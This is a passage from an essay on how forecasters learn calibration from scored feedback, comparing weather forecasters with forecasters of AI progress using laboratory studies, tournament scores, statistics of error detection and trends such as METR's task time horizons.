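Laboratory researchers can control who receives what feedback, but they usually study students rather than professionals. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff's 1980 experiment was the most intensive. Their volunteers answered 200 general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions, choosing between two answers and stating the probability that their choice was right. According to Stone and Opel, each person received a calibration graph and several scores after every session and spent five to ten minutes discussing them with an experimenter.

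The volunteers' calibration clearly improved, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) gives figures for 12 of them. Their overconfidence, the gap between their average stated probability and the share of answers they got right, fell from 6.3 percentage points to 2.0. Their calibration error fell from 0.015 to 0.005. This is an average of squared gaps, so the typical gap fell from about 12 points to about 7, though some of each gap is due to chance. The improvement did not carry over to tasks with the same kind of answer but different content.

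*The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) tested feedback on a task closer to weather forecasting. Students forecast the results of 55 college football games in each of four weekly sessions. Different groups received outcomes alone, or feedback on their calibration, their resolution or another statistical breakdown of their scores. Calibration feedback improved calibration and reduced over-forecasting, in a single step between the second and third sessions. Outcomes alone had very little effect, and feedback on resolution had little more.

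Benson and Önkal also noticed that people who received performance feedback switched from probabilities such as 63% to round ones such as 60%, and that the groups with calibration or resolution feedback used fewer different probabilities overall. This may have been sensible, because a person with 55 forecasts to learn from cannot check whether the events she gives 63% happen more often than those she gives 60%. But this is a change in how people report their beliefs, and they could make it without learning any more about football.

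Niu and Harvey point out that every group in this experiment received feedback, so practice might explain some of the changes. *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions* is relevant to the Denver forecasters' task because it tested people on giving ranges for future values in a series. The participants were overconfident at first and improved significantly after feedback.

Onkal and Muradoglu tested two kinds of outcome feedback as well as scores. In late 1991, 68 business students in Ankara forecast the prices of 34 stocks on the Istanbul exchange for four weeks. For each stock they divided 100% among six ranges, from a fall of more than 10% over the week to a rise of more than 10%. One group then saw only the closing prices. Another saw the actual price changes written next to their own probabilities. The third group saw all of this plus a calibration score, a comparison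 of their average probability for each range with how often prices ended up in it, and an overall accuracy score, which is a version of the Brier score that adds up the errors for all six ranges.

| Median scores (lower is better) | Calibration error, week 1 | Calibration error, week 4 | Overall score, week 1 | Overall score, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing prices only (19 students) | 0.061 | 0.035 | 0.873 | 0.882 |
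| Price changes beside own forecasts (24) | 0.088 | 0.030 | 0.914 | 0.891 |
| Full performance feedback (25) | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.887 | 0.818 |
| Giving every range an equal chance | 0.079 | 0.057 | 0.833 | 0.833 |

Calibration improved in all three groups, but Onkal and Muradoglu's conclusion that any form of feedback helps seems too strong. The bottom row is for an imaginary forecaster who never learns anything, and her calibration error also fell by more than a quarter, because prices in the fourth week were spread more evenly across the ranges. The result for the group that saw only prices barely met the researchers' 10% significance level (p = 0.097). There was again no group without feedback, and the prices were in the newspapers anyway.

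Their calibration measure was also coarse. It only compared the average probability for each range with the share of stocks that ended up there. CustomWeather's ten-day rain forecasts were nearly useless even though their average probability was almost exactly right.

The differences in overall score are more convincing and favour performance feedback. By the fourth week, the median student with full feedback scored better than someone who gave every range an equal chance, while the median students in the other two groups still scored worse. Onkal and Muradoglu also compared each student with someone who knew that week's base rates in advance. Students who saw only prices made no significant progress towards that standard. Those who saw price changes next to their own forecasts made some, and those with full feedback made the most, though only 16% of them reached it.

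Niu and Harvey ran a controlled experiment in which people forecast inflation from real historical figures for 20 countries, with the countries' names removed, so the researchers could show the true outcome immediately to some people and never to others. Outcome feedback reduced both over-forecasting and overconfidence, and the benefit lasted after the feedback stopped. More frequent feedback did not help further. Overall accuracy did not clearly improve, because people's forecasts also became more erratic, which cancelled out the gain from the smaller bias.

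Outcome feedback sometimes works, and Niu and Harvey think this depends on the task. In the experiments they review, it mostly failed when people answered unrelated general-knowledge questions or made judgments about what they saw, but it reduced bias when the questions were all of one kind, such as which of two causes of death was more common in Sweden. Rain forecasts are also all of one kind, which is probably the best argument that daily outcomes helped weather forecasters even before anybody scored them.

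### Whether calibration takes long to learn

The laboratory improvements came quickly, usually after one or two rounds of feedback. This is some evidence against the idea that years of daily feedback made weather forecasters well calibrated. Frederick Sanders (1963) provides more direct evidence. He analysed many short-range probability forecasts by instructors and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and found that even the inexperienced forecasters could be well calibrated and show skill, except for events that happened very rarely or nearly always.

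Sanders divided the forecaster's work into two parts. In "sorting", she puts occasions into groups ranked by how likely the event is. In "labelling", she estimates how often the event will happen in each group and uses that as the probability. Forecaster C sorted as well as B but labelled worse. Labelling is easier to learn, because anyone who has the frequencies for each group can do it, while sorting requires knowledge of the weather.

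Other evidence suggests that labelling is easy to learn. The Milwaukee forecaster with a year and a half of experience did at least as well as colleagues with much more. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, by Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, reports a study in which 153 business students made 52 football forecasts over 11 weeks, and less than half an hour of training on the app modestly improved their calibration. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, highlights a 2016 experiment in which one hour of training in probabilistic reasoning noticeably improved accuracy.

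People's calibration can improve even without feedback. Koriat and colleagues asked volunteers to answer ten general-knowledge questions normally, and then ten more after writing down every reason they could think of for and against each answer. Overconfidence fell from 9.1 points to 2.8, about as large an improvement as in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 11 sessions. In a second experiment, writing a reason against the chosen answer improved calibration, but writing one for it made no difference. So at least some overconfidence comes from overlooking contrary evidence, and a forecaster could correct that before learning any outcomes. Forecasters who have to justify a number to a neighbouring office might get some of the same benefit, although nobody seems to have tested this.

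These results count against the need for long practice, but much less against the need for scores, since people who learn quickly from feedback are still learning from it. Sanders's students were inexperienced, but they were studying meteorology alongside instructors who made the same kind of forecasts, so they were not starting from nothing. The rapid laboratory improvements did not carry over to different content, so a person who became calibrated on one subject in an afternoon might have to train again for the next.

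Some errors also persist despite long practice. The Weather Service had been issuing and checking rain probabilities for more than 40 years when Bickel and colleagues found many of its warm-season probabilities about five percentage points too low. A forecaster who sees only her overall Brier score is unlikely to notice such a small error. She would need to see how often it rained for each probability she uses.

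### What scores can teach

Forecasters learn from scores how to use the probability scale, which is the part of the job that needs the least knowledge of the weather. Stone and Opel tested this in art history by giving people either performance feedback or environmental feedback, which in this case meant teaching them about art. Performance feedback reduced people's overconfidence but did not improve their resolution (which Stone and Opel call discrimination). Environmental feedback improved their resolution but made them more overconfident. Benson and Önkal had likewise found that feedback on resolution did not improve it.

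Onkal and Muradoglu's students are a partial exception, since those given full performance feedback got slightly better at telling which price range a stock would end up in. But they also saw the price changes next to their own forecasts, which may have taught them something about the stocks. Stone and Opel expect performance feedback to leave resolution unchanged only when it comes without outcomes, so the two results don't really conflict.

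This limits how much scores could have improved rain forecasts, because nearly all of the Weather Service's skill came from resolution, which comes from observations, computer models and knowledge of the weather. Forecasters can also gain some resolution by combining their forecasts. At MIT, Sanders found that the average of two or more similarly experienced forecasters had more skill than the best individual. Better resolution can make people look better calibrated too. When Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained people to tell American handwriting from European in the 1970s, the trained group got 71% right, against 51% for the others, and was better calibrated. They attributed the better calibration to the task having become easier, because people tend to be overconfident about hard questions and best calibrated about moderately easy ones. Some of weather forecasters' calibration may come from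 the same effect, since predicting rain a day ahead is fairly easy with good models.

Continued scoring also helps find particular biases. The wind error in Western Australia came from badly placed instruments, and the forecasters could not have learned about it in training. Any new model or weather station can introduce a similar error, and even a forecaster who learned to use the probability scale well years ago will pass it on to the public unless somebody checks. Forecasters probably learned to use the scale in months rather than decades, so continued verification does more to maintain their calibration than to teach it.

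What they learned also seems specific to the kind of forecast. The Denver forecasters had been stating rain probabilities for years, but they were overconfident when they put probabilities on temperature ranges, a new task for which they received no scores during the experiment.

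## How much scored practice forecasters of AI have had

If people can learn to use the probability scale in months, forecasters of AI should be able to learn it too, as long as their forecasts are scored often enough. So far they have had few scores, and many of the scored outcomes depend on one another.

### Counting settled forecasts

In the St. Louis routine of 1972–73, a forecaster wrote three probabilities of rain per shift. If she worked 200 such shifts a year, she would make 600 forecasts for a single place and learn each outcome within about two days. The busiest forecasters in the experiment made forecasts at a rate of roughly 300 a year. Forecasters today produce many more numbers because they cover a whole region, but neighbouring towns often get the same rain.

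From June to October 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had settled by mid-2025, many of which had nothing to do with AI. Someone who answered all 38 received about 13 scores a year, and the next batch of scores is not due until 2030.

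*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) covers 111 questions on the public forecasting platform Metaculus. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned them in 2019, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of them had settled, and Metaculus had settled 152 AI questions across its whole site by about the same time. A rain forecaster makes 152 forecasts in three months. Probably no one answered all 152 Metaculus questions, since each tournament question drew only 25 to 100 people.

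The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), should produce scores faster. Its members answer new questions every month, and the panel will run for three years, according to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Connacher Murphy (not the meteorologist Allan Murphy), Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analyse its early forecasts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

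But many of those questions have distant dates. The published highlights of three monthly waves include only six quantities with a 2026 date:

- The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, on the wave of late 2025, has four of them: a score on a coding test, the share of junior staff among new hires, the value of AI companies per employee, and data-centre capacity.
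- The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) adds the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.
- The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) adds losses from cybercrime. Panellists gave one figure in case AI progress up to 2030 is slow and another in case it is rapid, so strictly nobody will know which 2026 figure to score until 2030.

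Two scores per wave would give each panellist 24 a year. The full surveys contain more questions than the highlights, so the true number may be nearer 60, which is still a tenth of the rain forecaster's total.

Other forecasters of AI have made a set of predictions for a single year. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario with 15 numerical predictions about 2025. In a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI, 421 people answered 11 questions about the same year.

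| | Settled forecasts per person, at most | Time from forecast to outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rain forecaster, one place | about 600 a year | up to 2 days |
| Persuasion tournament, all subjects | 38 in three years | up to 3 years, then 8 |
| Metaculus AI tournament | 69 by June 2023 | 6 months to over 6 years |
| LEAP | perhaps 24 to 60 a year | months to 75 years |
| *AI 2027* | 15 for 2025 | months |
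| AI Digest survey | 10 for 2025 (one question lapsed) | about a year |

### How many forecasts it takes to find an error

If events that a forecaster gives an 80% chance happen only 70% of the time, she needs enough of those forecasts to tell the error from luck. The usual measure of luck is the standard error of a frequency, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the probability of the event and n is the number of forecasts. A common rule of thumb is to take a gap seriously when it exceeds two standard errors.

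A forecaster whose 80% forecasts come true 70% of the time needs 64 of them for the gap to equal two standard errors. This uses the standard error she would have if she were perfectly calibrated, 0.4/√n. Using the observed frequency of 70% instead gives 0.458/√n, and she needs 84.

Those numbers are on the low side. With 64 forecasts and a true frequency of 70%, she has only about an even chance of seeing a gap of at least ten points, because chance is as likely to narrow the gap as to widen it. She needs about 140 forecasts to have an 80% chance of catching the error. If the events happened 75% of the time, she would need about 540 for the same chance, and the errors Bickel and colleagues found in the Weather Service's warm-season forecasts were about that size.

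The 64 to 84 forecasts needed must all be forecasts of 80%. A rain forecaster who says 80% one time in twenty makes that many in two or three years. A LEAP panellist with 60 settled forecasts a year, one in ten of them at 80%, would need 11 to 14 years.

Forecasters can build a record at a single probability faster by giving ranges. Someone who gives an 80% credible interval for every quantity makes an 80% forecast each time, whatever the quantity. The AI Digest asked for optional 80% intervals on seven of its questions, and at seven a year, someone who answered all of them would collect 64 in about nine years. A forecaster who groups all her forecasts above 60% will also detect general overconfidence sooner, though she won't learn which probabilities to change.

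### Questions that depend on one trend

This arithmetic assumes that the outcomes are independent, but the outcomes of many AI questions are not. If AI systems improve faster than expected, they will probably beat expectations on mathematics, coding and computer use in the same year. A forecaster who misjudged the general pace would then have many scores affected by one mistake.

Statisticians adjust for this with an effective number of forecasts:

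effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two outcomes, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always come out the same way. When ρ is 0.05, 84 questions are worth about 16 independent ones. When ρ is 0.2, they are worth fewer than five, and adding questions barely helps because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. Nobody seems to have measured ρ for questions about AI.

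Rain forecasts are also correlated, since one storm can cause rain in three forecast periods in a row, but a year brings dozens of separate weather systems. AI forecasters have had roughly one trend to learn from since 2022, whether or not it proves stable. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a 2026 essay from Astral Codex Ten, reports that some forecasting experts accept this reasoning. They suggest treating the underestimates of 2022 to 2026 as "one big correlated failure", which would make them much weaker evidence that something is wrong with the forecasters' methods.

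Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the share of the AI Digest's 80% intervals that contained the true value on each of seven questions. The share ranges from 57.7% for the revenue of AI companies to 87.0% for a software-engineering test. Across all seven questions, about 77.5% of the 906 intervals contained the true value. This looks like excellent calibration, and if the intervals were independent, chance would rarely move the figure by more than 2.7 points.

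However, the 906 intervals were scored against only seven true values. Judging by how much the share varies between questions, the pooled figure has a standard error of about four points, so the intervals provide roughly as much information as 100 independent ones. Even that assumes the seven questions were unrelated, and five of them were about AI systems' test scores.

### The scores so far

The persuasion tournament has produced the starkest results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to results AI systems later achieved. The first three rows cover language model tests in competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts.

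| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent and the superforecasters' probabilities correct, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000. If the outcomes all depended on the same trend, so that the Olympiad gold guaranteed the other three, the chance would be 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. For the experts, the figures are about 1 in 500 and 1 in 12. For each group, the right figure presumably lies between these two. The superforecasters still did badly, but the experts' result could be ordinary bad luck.

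The participants did not underestimate progress in every technology. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to quantities that changed slowly and to unlikely events that did not happen.

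LEAP's forecasts have begun to look too low as well. In November and December 2025, panellists predicted the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. A reader commented on the institute's post that the set then had only 15 problems, so the median expert had in effect predicted two correct answers for 2026, and GPT-5.2 got five. At the time of the forecast, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones.

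In April and May 2026, panellists forecast the longest software task that an AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The best so far was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May METR, which measures these task lengths, added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours, with more than seven months of the year left.

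A forecast of 14% for the end of 2026 can prove too low at any time during the year, but it cannot prove too high until the year ends. The first errors found will therefore nearly always be underestimates, so these two results make LEAP's record look more one-sided than it will once the organisers have scored every question that falls due.

The forecasts in *AI 2027* erred in the other direction. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, compares how fast each quantity moved with the scenario and estimates that progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly ahead of prediction, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached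 $500 billion some months later than predicted.

The 65% figure depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, where the scenario was mostly on pace, so the authors averaged within categories before combining them. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors were grading their own predictions, so it is reassuring that they chose the method that makes their scenario look worse. The forecast for the length of coding tasks was harder to grade because their published graph contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace on that graph but 104% of the pace their model implied.

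One of the graders later wrote, in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, that revenue had pulled further ahead of the scenario since the grading. The grader also explained that "uplift", the speed-up that AI gives to AI research, got a very low mark because the authors had mostly changed their estimate of its starting level, and had changed their view of its growth much less.

Respondents to the AI Digest survey were not consistently too high or too low. They were almost exactly right on two of the five tests, too low on two and too high on SWE-bench Verified. They expected three AI companies to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. One respondent, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence,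 found that her own forecasts had been somewhat too high on the tests and much too low on revenue.

| Group | Who graded | Direction of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tournament | the organiser | AI progress faster than forecast, above all for superforecasters |
| LEAP | the organiser | faster than forecast, on the first results |
| *AI 2027* | its authors | slower than forecast overall, revenue slightly faster |
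| AI Digest survey | Epoch AI, the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project | tests mixed, revenue too low, public concern too high |
| Metaculus AI tournament | Open Philanthropy, which commissioned it | tests too low, computing power and publications too high, no bias overall |

Almost everyone in the table graded their own forecasts or project. The Weather Service and the Australian Bureau also graded their own forecasts, so the practice isn't improper in itself. But outsiders such as Bickel and colleagues could check the Weather Service's public forecasts, whereas Prieto warns that nobody else had thoroughly vetted his results.

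The most recent evidence on calibration covers far more than AI. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (October 2026) reported an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched the observed frequencies but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. So crowds can be calibrated over many subjects together and still be off on one of them. Metaculus fits this pattern, since its forecasters did worse on AI questions than on its questions as a whole.

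### Whether anyone improved

Nobody appears to have shown that a forecaster of AI got better after seeing their scores. Showing this would require giving the same people at least two rounds of comparable questions, and preferably comparing them with a second group who did not see their scores.

Forecasts made after the tournament are not encouraging. The institute published the forecasters' underestimates in September 2025, and two months later LEAP's panellists underestimated AI performance on a coding test by more than half. This doesn't really test whether scoring improves forecasts, because the two groups were not all the same people and reading about somebody else's errors is a weak form of feedback.

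Forecasters of AI change their minds. The AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines during 2025. LEAP asked 264 experts and superforecasters one of its first questions again after nine months. Both groups had raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040, the superforecasters by about twice as much. Nobody knows yet whether either revision was an improvement. New evidence can also lead forecasters to overcorrect. Before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, the median AI Digest forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was about 30% below the eventual result. Forecasts made afterwards were about 10% above it.

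A better test may come soon. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited people to a second round of the survey, so anyone who took part in both can compare their scores. As in the Dutch weather experiment, though, the second year might be easier or harder to forecast than the first.

### What short-run questions train

People who forecast next year's AI test scores are often also asked about 2040 or 2100, and the later dates matter most for policy. Does practice on near-term questions help with long-term ones?

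There is a reasonable case that practice on short-run forecasts improves long-run ones. A forecaster who learns that her 80% intervals are too narrow has learned that she is overconfident, and laboratory work on calibration suggests that people learn this quickly. Many long-run forecasts are also built from a series of short-run ones. The AI Futures Project used the scores on its short-run predictions to revise its long-run forecast. It calculated that if progress continued at 65% of its scenario's pace, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, then moved the dates later to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. Prieto found no loss of accuracy on Metaculus between questions less than a year from settling and those about two years away, although two years is a short horizon for forecasting AI.

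Practice with one kind of forecast may not help with another. The Denver forecasters' years of practice with rain did not carry over to fixed temperature ranges. In the persuasion tournament, accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-run risks. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with so few questions, luck makes up much of each person's score, which would hide a modest relationship. Still, nobody can yet use the scores to tell whose long-run estimates to trust.

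Skill at forecasting AI test scores may not carry over even to other short-run questions. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with good records on AI earned them by extending trends in technical capability. Their record on politics, the economy and culture is worse, and Nardo expects those to matter more from now on. Consistent with this, AI Digest respondents forecast test scores much better than revenue or public opinion.

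I think short-run practice helps with part of a long-run forecast. Forecasters can get a score each year for predicting how long a task AI systems will manage by December, but not for predicting how long that task must be before AI can take over research, or what happens to the economy when it does. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later predicted the test results about equally well. Epoch AI notes that Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that such machines are decades away, disagree mostly about what the tests mean. Both could forecast the results well every year and still disagree just as much.

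## Repeating conditions in the atmosphere and in AI

A forecaster of AI can learn from her scores only if the future resembles the past in some respect. A person who guesses coin flips gets instant, clear feedback but never improves, because past flips don't help her predict the next one.

### What makes an environment learnable

Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, use the example of a coin to separate two limits on what people can learn: the quality of the feedback and the predictability of the task. Weather forecasters get good feedback, and their task is fairly predictable. They see the same cues (signs that help them judge, such as falling air pressure) every day, and the cues mean much the same thing each time. Political forecasters often wait a long time for an ambiguous outcome, and may have no similar events to generalize from.

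The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about experts but arrived at much the same view. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which people's intuitions went wrong, while Klein had studied professionals, such as fire commanders, whose quick judgments were often good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agree that people develop skilled intuition only if their environment is regular and they have enough opportunity to learn its regularities, through long practice with rapid and clear feedback. They call an environment "high-validity" if it has stable relationships between cues and later events. A building about to collapse in a fire probably shows early signs, so a commander can learn them. A share about to rise shows no public signs, because buyers would already have acted on them and raised the price.

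A high-validity environment can still be very uncertain. Kahneman and Klein's examples are bridge and poker, where skilled players make better bets without winning every hand. They put share prices and long-term political events at the other extreme, as practically unpredictable. They blame the failure of Tetlock's experts on the task, and ask how anyone could have known what the twentieth century would have been like if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been girls. They may be right about decades, but their view is too strong for shorter periods. Superforecasters beat intelligence analysts on political questions that mostly settled within a year, and they could not have kept doing so if the outcomes had been unpredictable.

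The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls learning environments "kind" when feedback is accurate and plentiful, and "wicked" when it is poor, misleading or missing. His best-known example is an early twentieth-century New York physician with a reputation for spotting typhoid before anyone else could. The physician was giving his patients the disease by feeling each one's tongue without washing his hands in between.

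Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, make the distinction more exact. People learn in one setting and apply what they learned in another, and the environment is kind if the two settings match apart from random noise. For example, a personnel manager might learn that a test predicts how well new staff will do their jobs. If the local university then lowers its admission standards, the manager's experience comes from a different pool of applicants, and more of that experience may not help.

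Gideon Keren, who ran the bridge study, argued similarly that feedback on one case improves calibration on the next only if the cases are related. A volunteer who finds out she was wrong about the length of the Nile learns little about how sure to be of the date of a battle, but a bridge player who loses a contract she thought safe learns something about the next hand of that type. This fits the experiments with unrelated general-knowledge questions, in which outcomes alone taught people little, although compiled scores helped Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's volunteers become less overconfident.

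Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, thought that researchers had disagreed about experts for so long because they studied different tasks. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and found that they performed poorly. Cognitive scientists had studied fields such as physics and found impressive skill. Shanteau listed weather forecasters, livestock judges, astronomers and chess masters among the good performers, and stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts among the poor ones. Physicians were on both lists because they do some of their tasks well and others badly.

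He also listed features of tasks that go with good performance. Applying them to rain and to AI takes some judgment:

| Experts tend to do well when | Rain tomorrow | AI test scores next year |
|---|---|---|
| the thing they judge stays still | no | no |
| they judge things, not people's behaviour | yes | partly, since companies choose what to build |
| they agree about what they are looking at | mostly | often not |
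| the problem is fairly predictable | yes | yes, while trends last |
| people expect some errors | yes | yes |
| the task repeats | every day | every year, with new tests |
| they get feedback | within two days | after months |
| objective analysis is possible | yes | yes |
| they can break the problem into parts | yes | partly |
| decision aids are common | yes | some |

Rain doesn't meet the first item, yet forecasters predict it well, so these features are tendencies rather than requirements. The weather changes all the time, but the way it changes stays the same, and that seems to be enough for good forecasts.

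### How far the weather repeats itself

The laws of motion and heat that govern the atmosphere do not change, and many useful patterns, such as a cold front arriving from the west, come back several times a month. But the weather as a whole hardly repeats. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz searched five years of Northern Hemisphere weather maps for pairs of days that resembled each other and found many mediocre matches but no really good one. Huug van den Dool estimated in 1994 that meteorologists would need roughly 10³⁰ years of records to find two maps that matched across the hemisphere within the error of the observations. Good matches are far easier to find over a small area, so a forecaster in Vermont learns from situations that are alike in the few respects that matter for tomorrow's rain.

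Lorenz used his near-matches to study how quickly similar weather diverges. Six years earlier he had shown that even a simple set of equations for moving air could turn tiny initial differences into completely different outcomes, a property mathematicians now call chaos. From the 1969 maps he estimated that very small errors double in about two and a half days. At that rate, halving the error in today's observations would add only two and a half days of useful forecast. Errors in small features such as individual clouds double much faster and spread to larger ones, so even near-perfect observations would not extend forecasts indefinitely. Lorenz's work led meteorologists to put the limit for detailed forecasts at about two weeks.

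Recent estimates are close to this. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, ran very detailed global models from almost identical starting points. They put the current practical limit for forecasting midlatitude weather at about ten days, and calculated that observations ten times as accurate would extend it by up to five days. They saw much less room to improve forecasts of small features such as thunderstorms.

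Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, dispute the two-week limit. They adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecasts matched the weather that followed, and the forecasts then kept some skill for more than 30 days. But the adjustments required data on that later weather, which forecasters don't have when they make a forecast. Other researchers have found that models of this kind do not amplify tiny errors as physics-based models do, so the result may reflect GraphCast's behavior more than the atmosphere's predictability.

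Past the limit, forecasters can still fall back on the base rate, so the error of a sensible forecast stops growing there.

How regular the conditions are also depends on what forecasters are predicting. In *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997) found much larger differences between forecasting temperature and forecasting precipitation than between individual forecasters. They also found that the predictability of each task was an excellent indicator of forecast accuracy. Kahneman and Klein, citing the same researchers, say forecasters predict routine temperature and rain better than hail. They call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule in most professions.

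### Regularities in AI progress

AI progress has regularities too. The length of software tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, which METR calls their "time horizon", has doubled at fairly regular intervals since 2019. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best score on it has risen in a nearly straight line for years at a time.

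However, the rates have changed. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days for the full series since 2019, 131 days for data since 2023, and 89 days for data since 2024. Later estimates are longer than 89 days. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives 4.2 months for the version of METR's measure that requires 80% success, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gives roughly four months. The newest systems are also near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure, so a further change of pace would currently be hard to detect.

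The choice between these rates matters more the further ahead a forecaster looks:

| Doubling time | Growth in 1 year | Growth in 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.6 times | about 50 times |
| 131 days | 7 times | about 330 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | about 500 times |
| 89 days | 17 times | about 5,000 times |

A forecaster who expects a pace between the slowest and fastest rows must allow for a fivefold difference after one year and a hundredfold difference after three. Errors in a weather model grow similarly, but they level off at the base rate. Errors in AI forecasts have no such ceiling, because there is no record of what AI is usually like three years ahead.

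She also has to decide how much of the past to use. For rain, a longer record is nearly always better. For METR's series, a longer record includes more models but gives weight to a period of slower progress, while a shorter one reflects only the recent pace and includes few models. If the 89-day figure was partly luck, the later readings of about four months are what one would expect.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration on its capabilities index to April 2024. The best score rose about 15 points a year after that month, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year. A forecast that extended the earlier rate from April 2024 to the end of 2025 would have been about 12 points too low, or a year and a half of progress at the old rate. The index has since risen steadily again. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI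 gives a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024.

These trends are also less well understood than the regularities of weather. Meteorologists know why a cold front brings rain. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, distinguish causal models from non-causal ones, which extend a trend without explaining it. Their example of a very successful non-causal model is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip keeps doubling, which they note does not explain what drives the trend. AI forecasters know some of what drives their trends, such as growing computing power and spending, but they cannot calculate the growth rate from these causes the way a weather model calculates tomorrow's wind. So when the rate changes, they may not know whether the change will last.

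### When the process itself changes

Statisticians call a process stationary if its statistical behaviour stays the same over time. Lessons drawn from past cases of a non-stationary process may be out of date because the process has since changed.

Hogarth and colleagues generally count such environments as wicked, except when people can learn the pattern of change, as they can with the seasons. A forecaster who has seen several winters expects January to be colder than July, so the difference does not harm her calibration. Steady exponential growth is also a learnable pattern, so AI's continued improvement does not by itself make it unpredictable. Changes in the growth rate are harder to predict. Epoch's index shows one clear change since 2023, and one example is not enough to learn how often such changes happen, which way they go or what precedes them.

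AI systems that speed up AI research could change the pace of progress, and the start of that change would be easy to miss. Suppose the doubling time starts at 120 days. It might stay there, or each doubling might take 10% less time than the one before. Three doublings would take 360 days in the first case and 325 in the second, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. Ten would take 1,200 days in the first case and about 780 in the second. The second pattern can't continue forever, since it would fit an infinite number of doublings into 1,200 days, but a forecaster with one year of data could not tell which case she was in or when the pattern would fail. The pace could also fall, for instance if companies could no longer afford to keep increasing their computing power.

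The atmosphere isn't quite stationary either. As the climate warms, past frequencies become less reliable, and American meteorologists recalculate their climatological averages every ten years. Their computer models change more often. But a rain forecaster who makes 600 forecasts a year will see thousands of outcomes before the climate has shifted much. The pace of AI progress nearly doubled within the three years it took to settle 38 questions from the persuasion tournament. Learning depends on how fast the process changes compared with how fast feedback arrives, and AI forecasters are far worse off in this respect.

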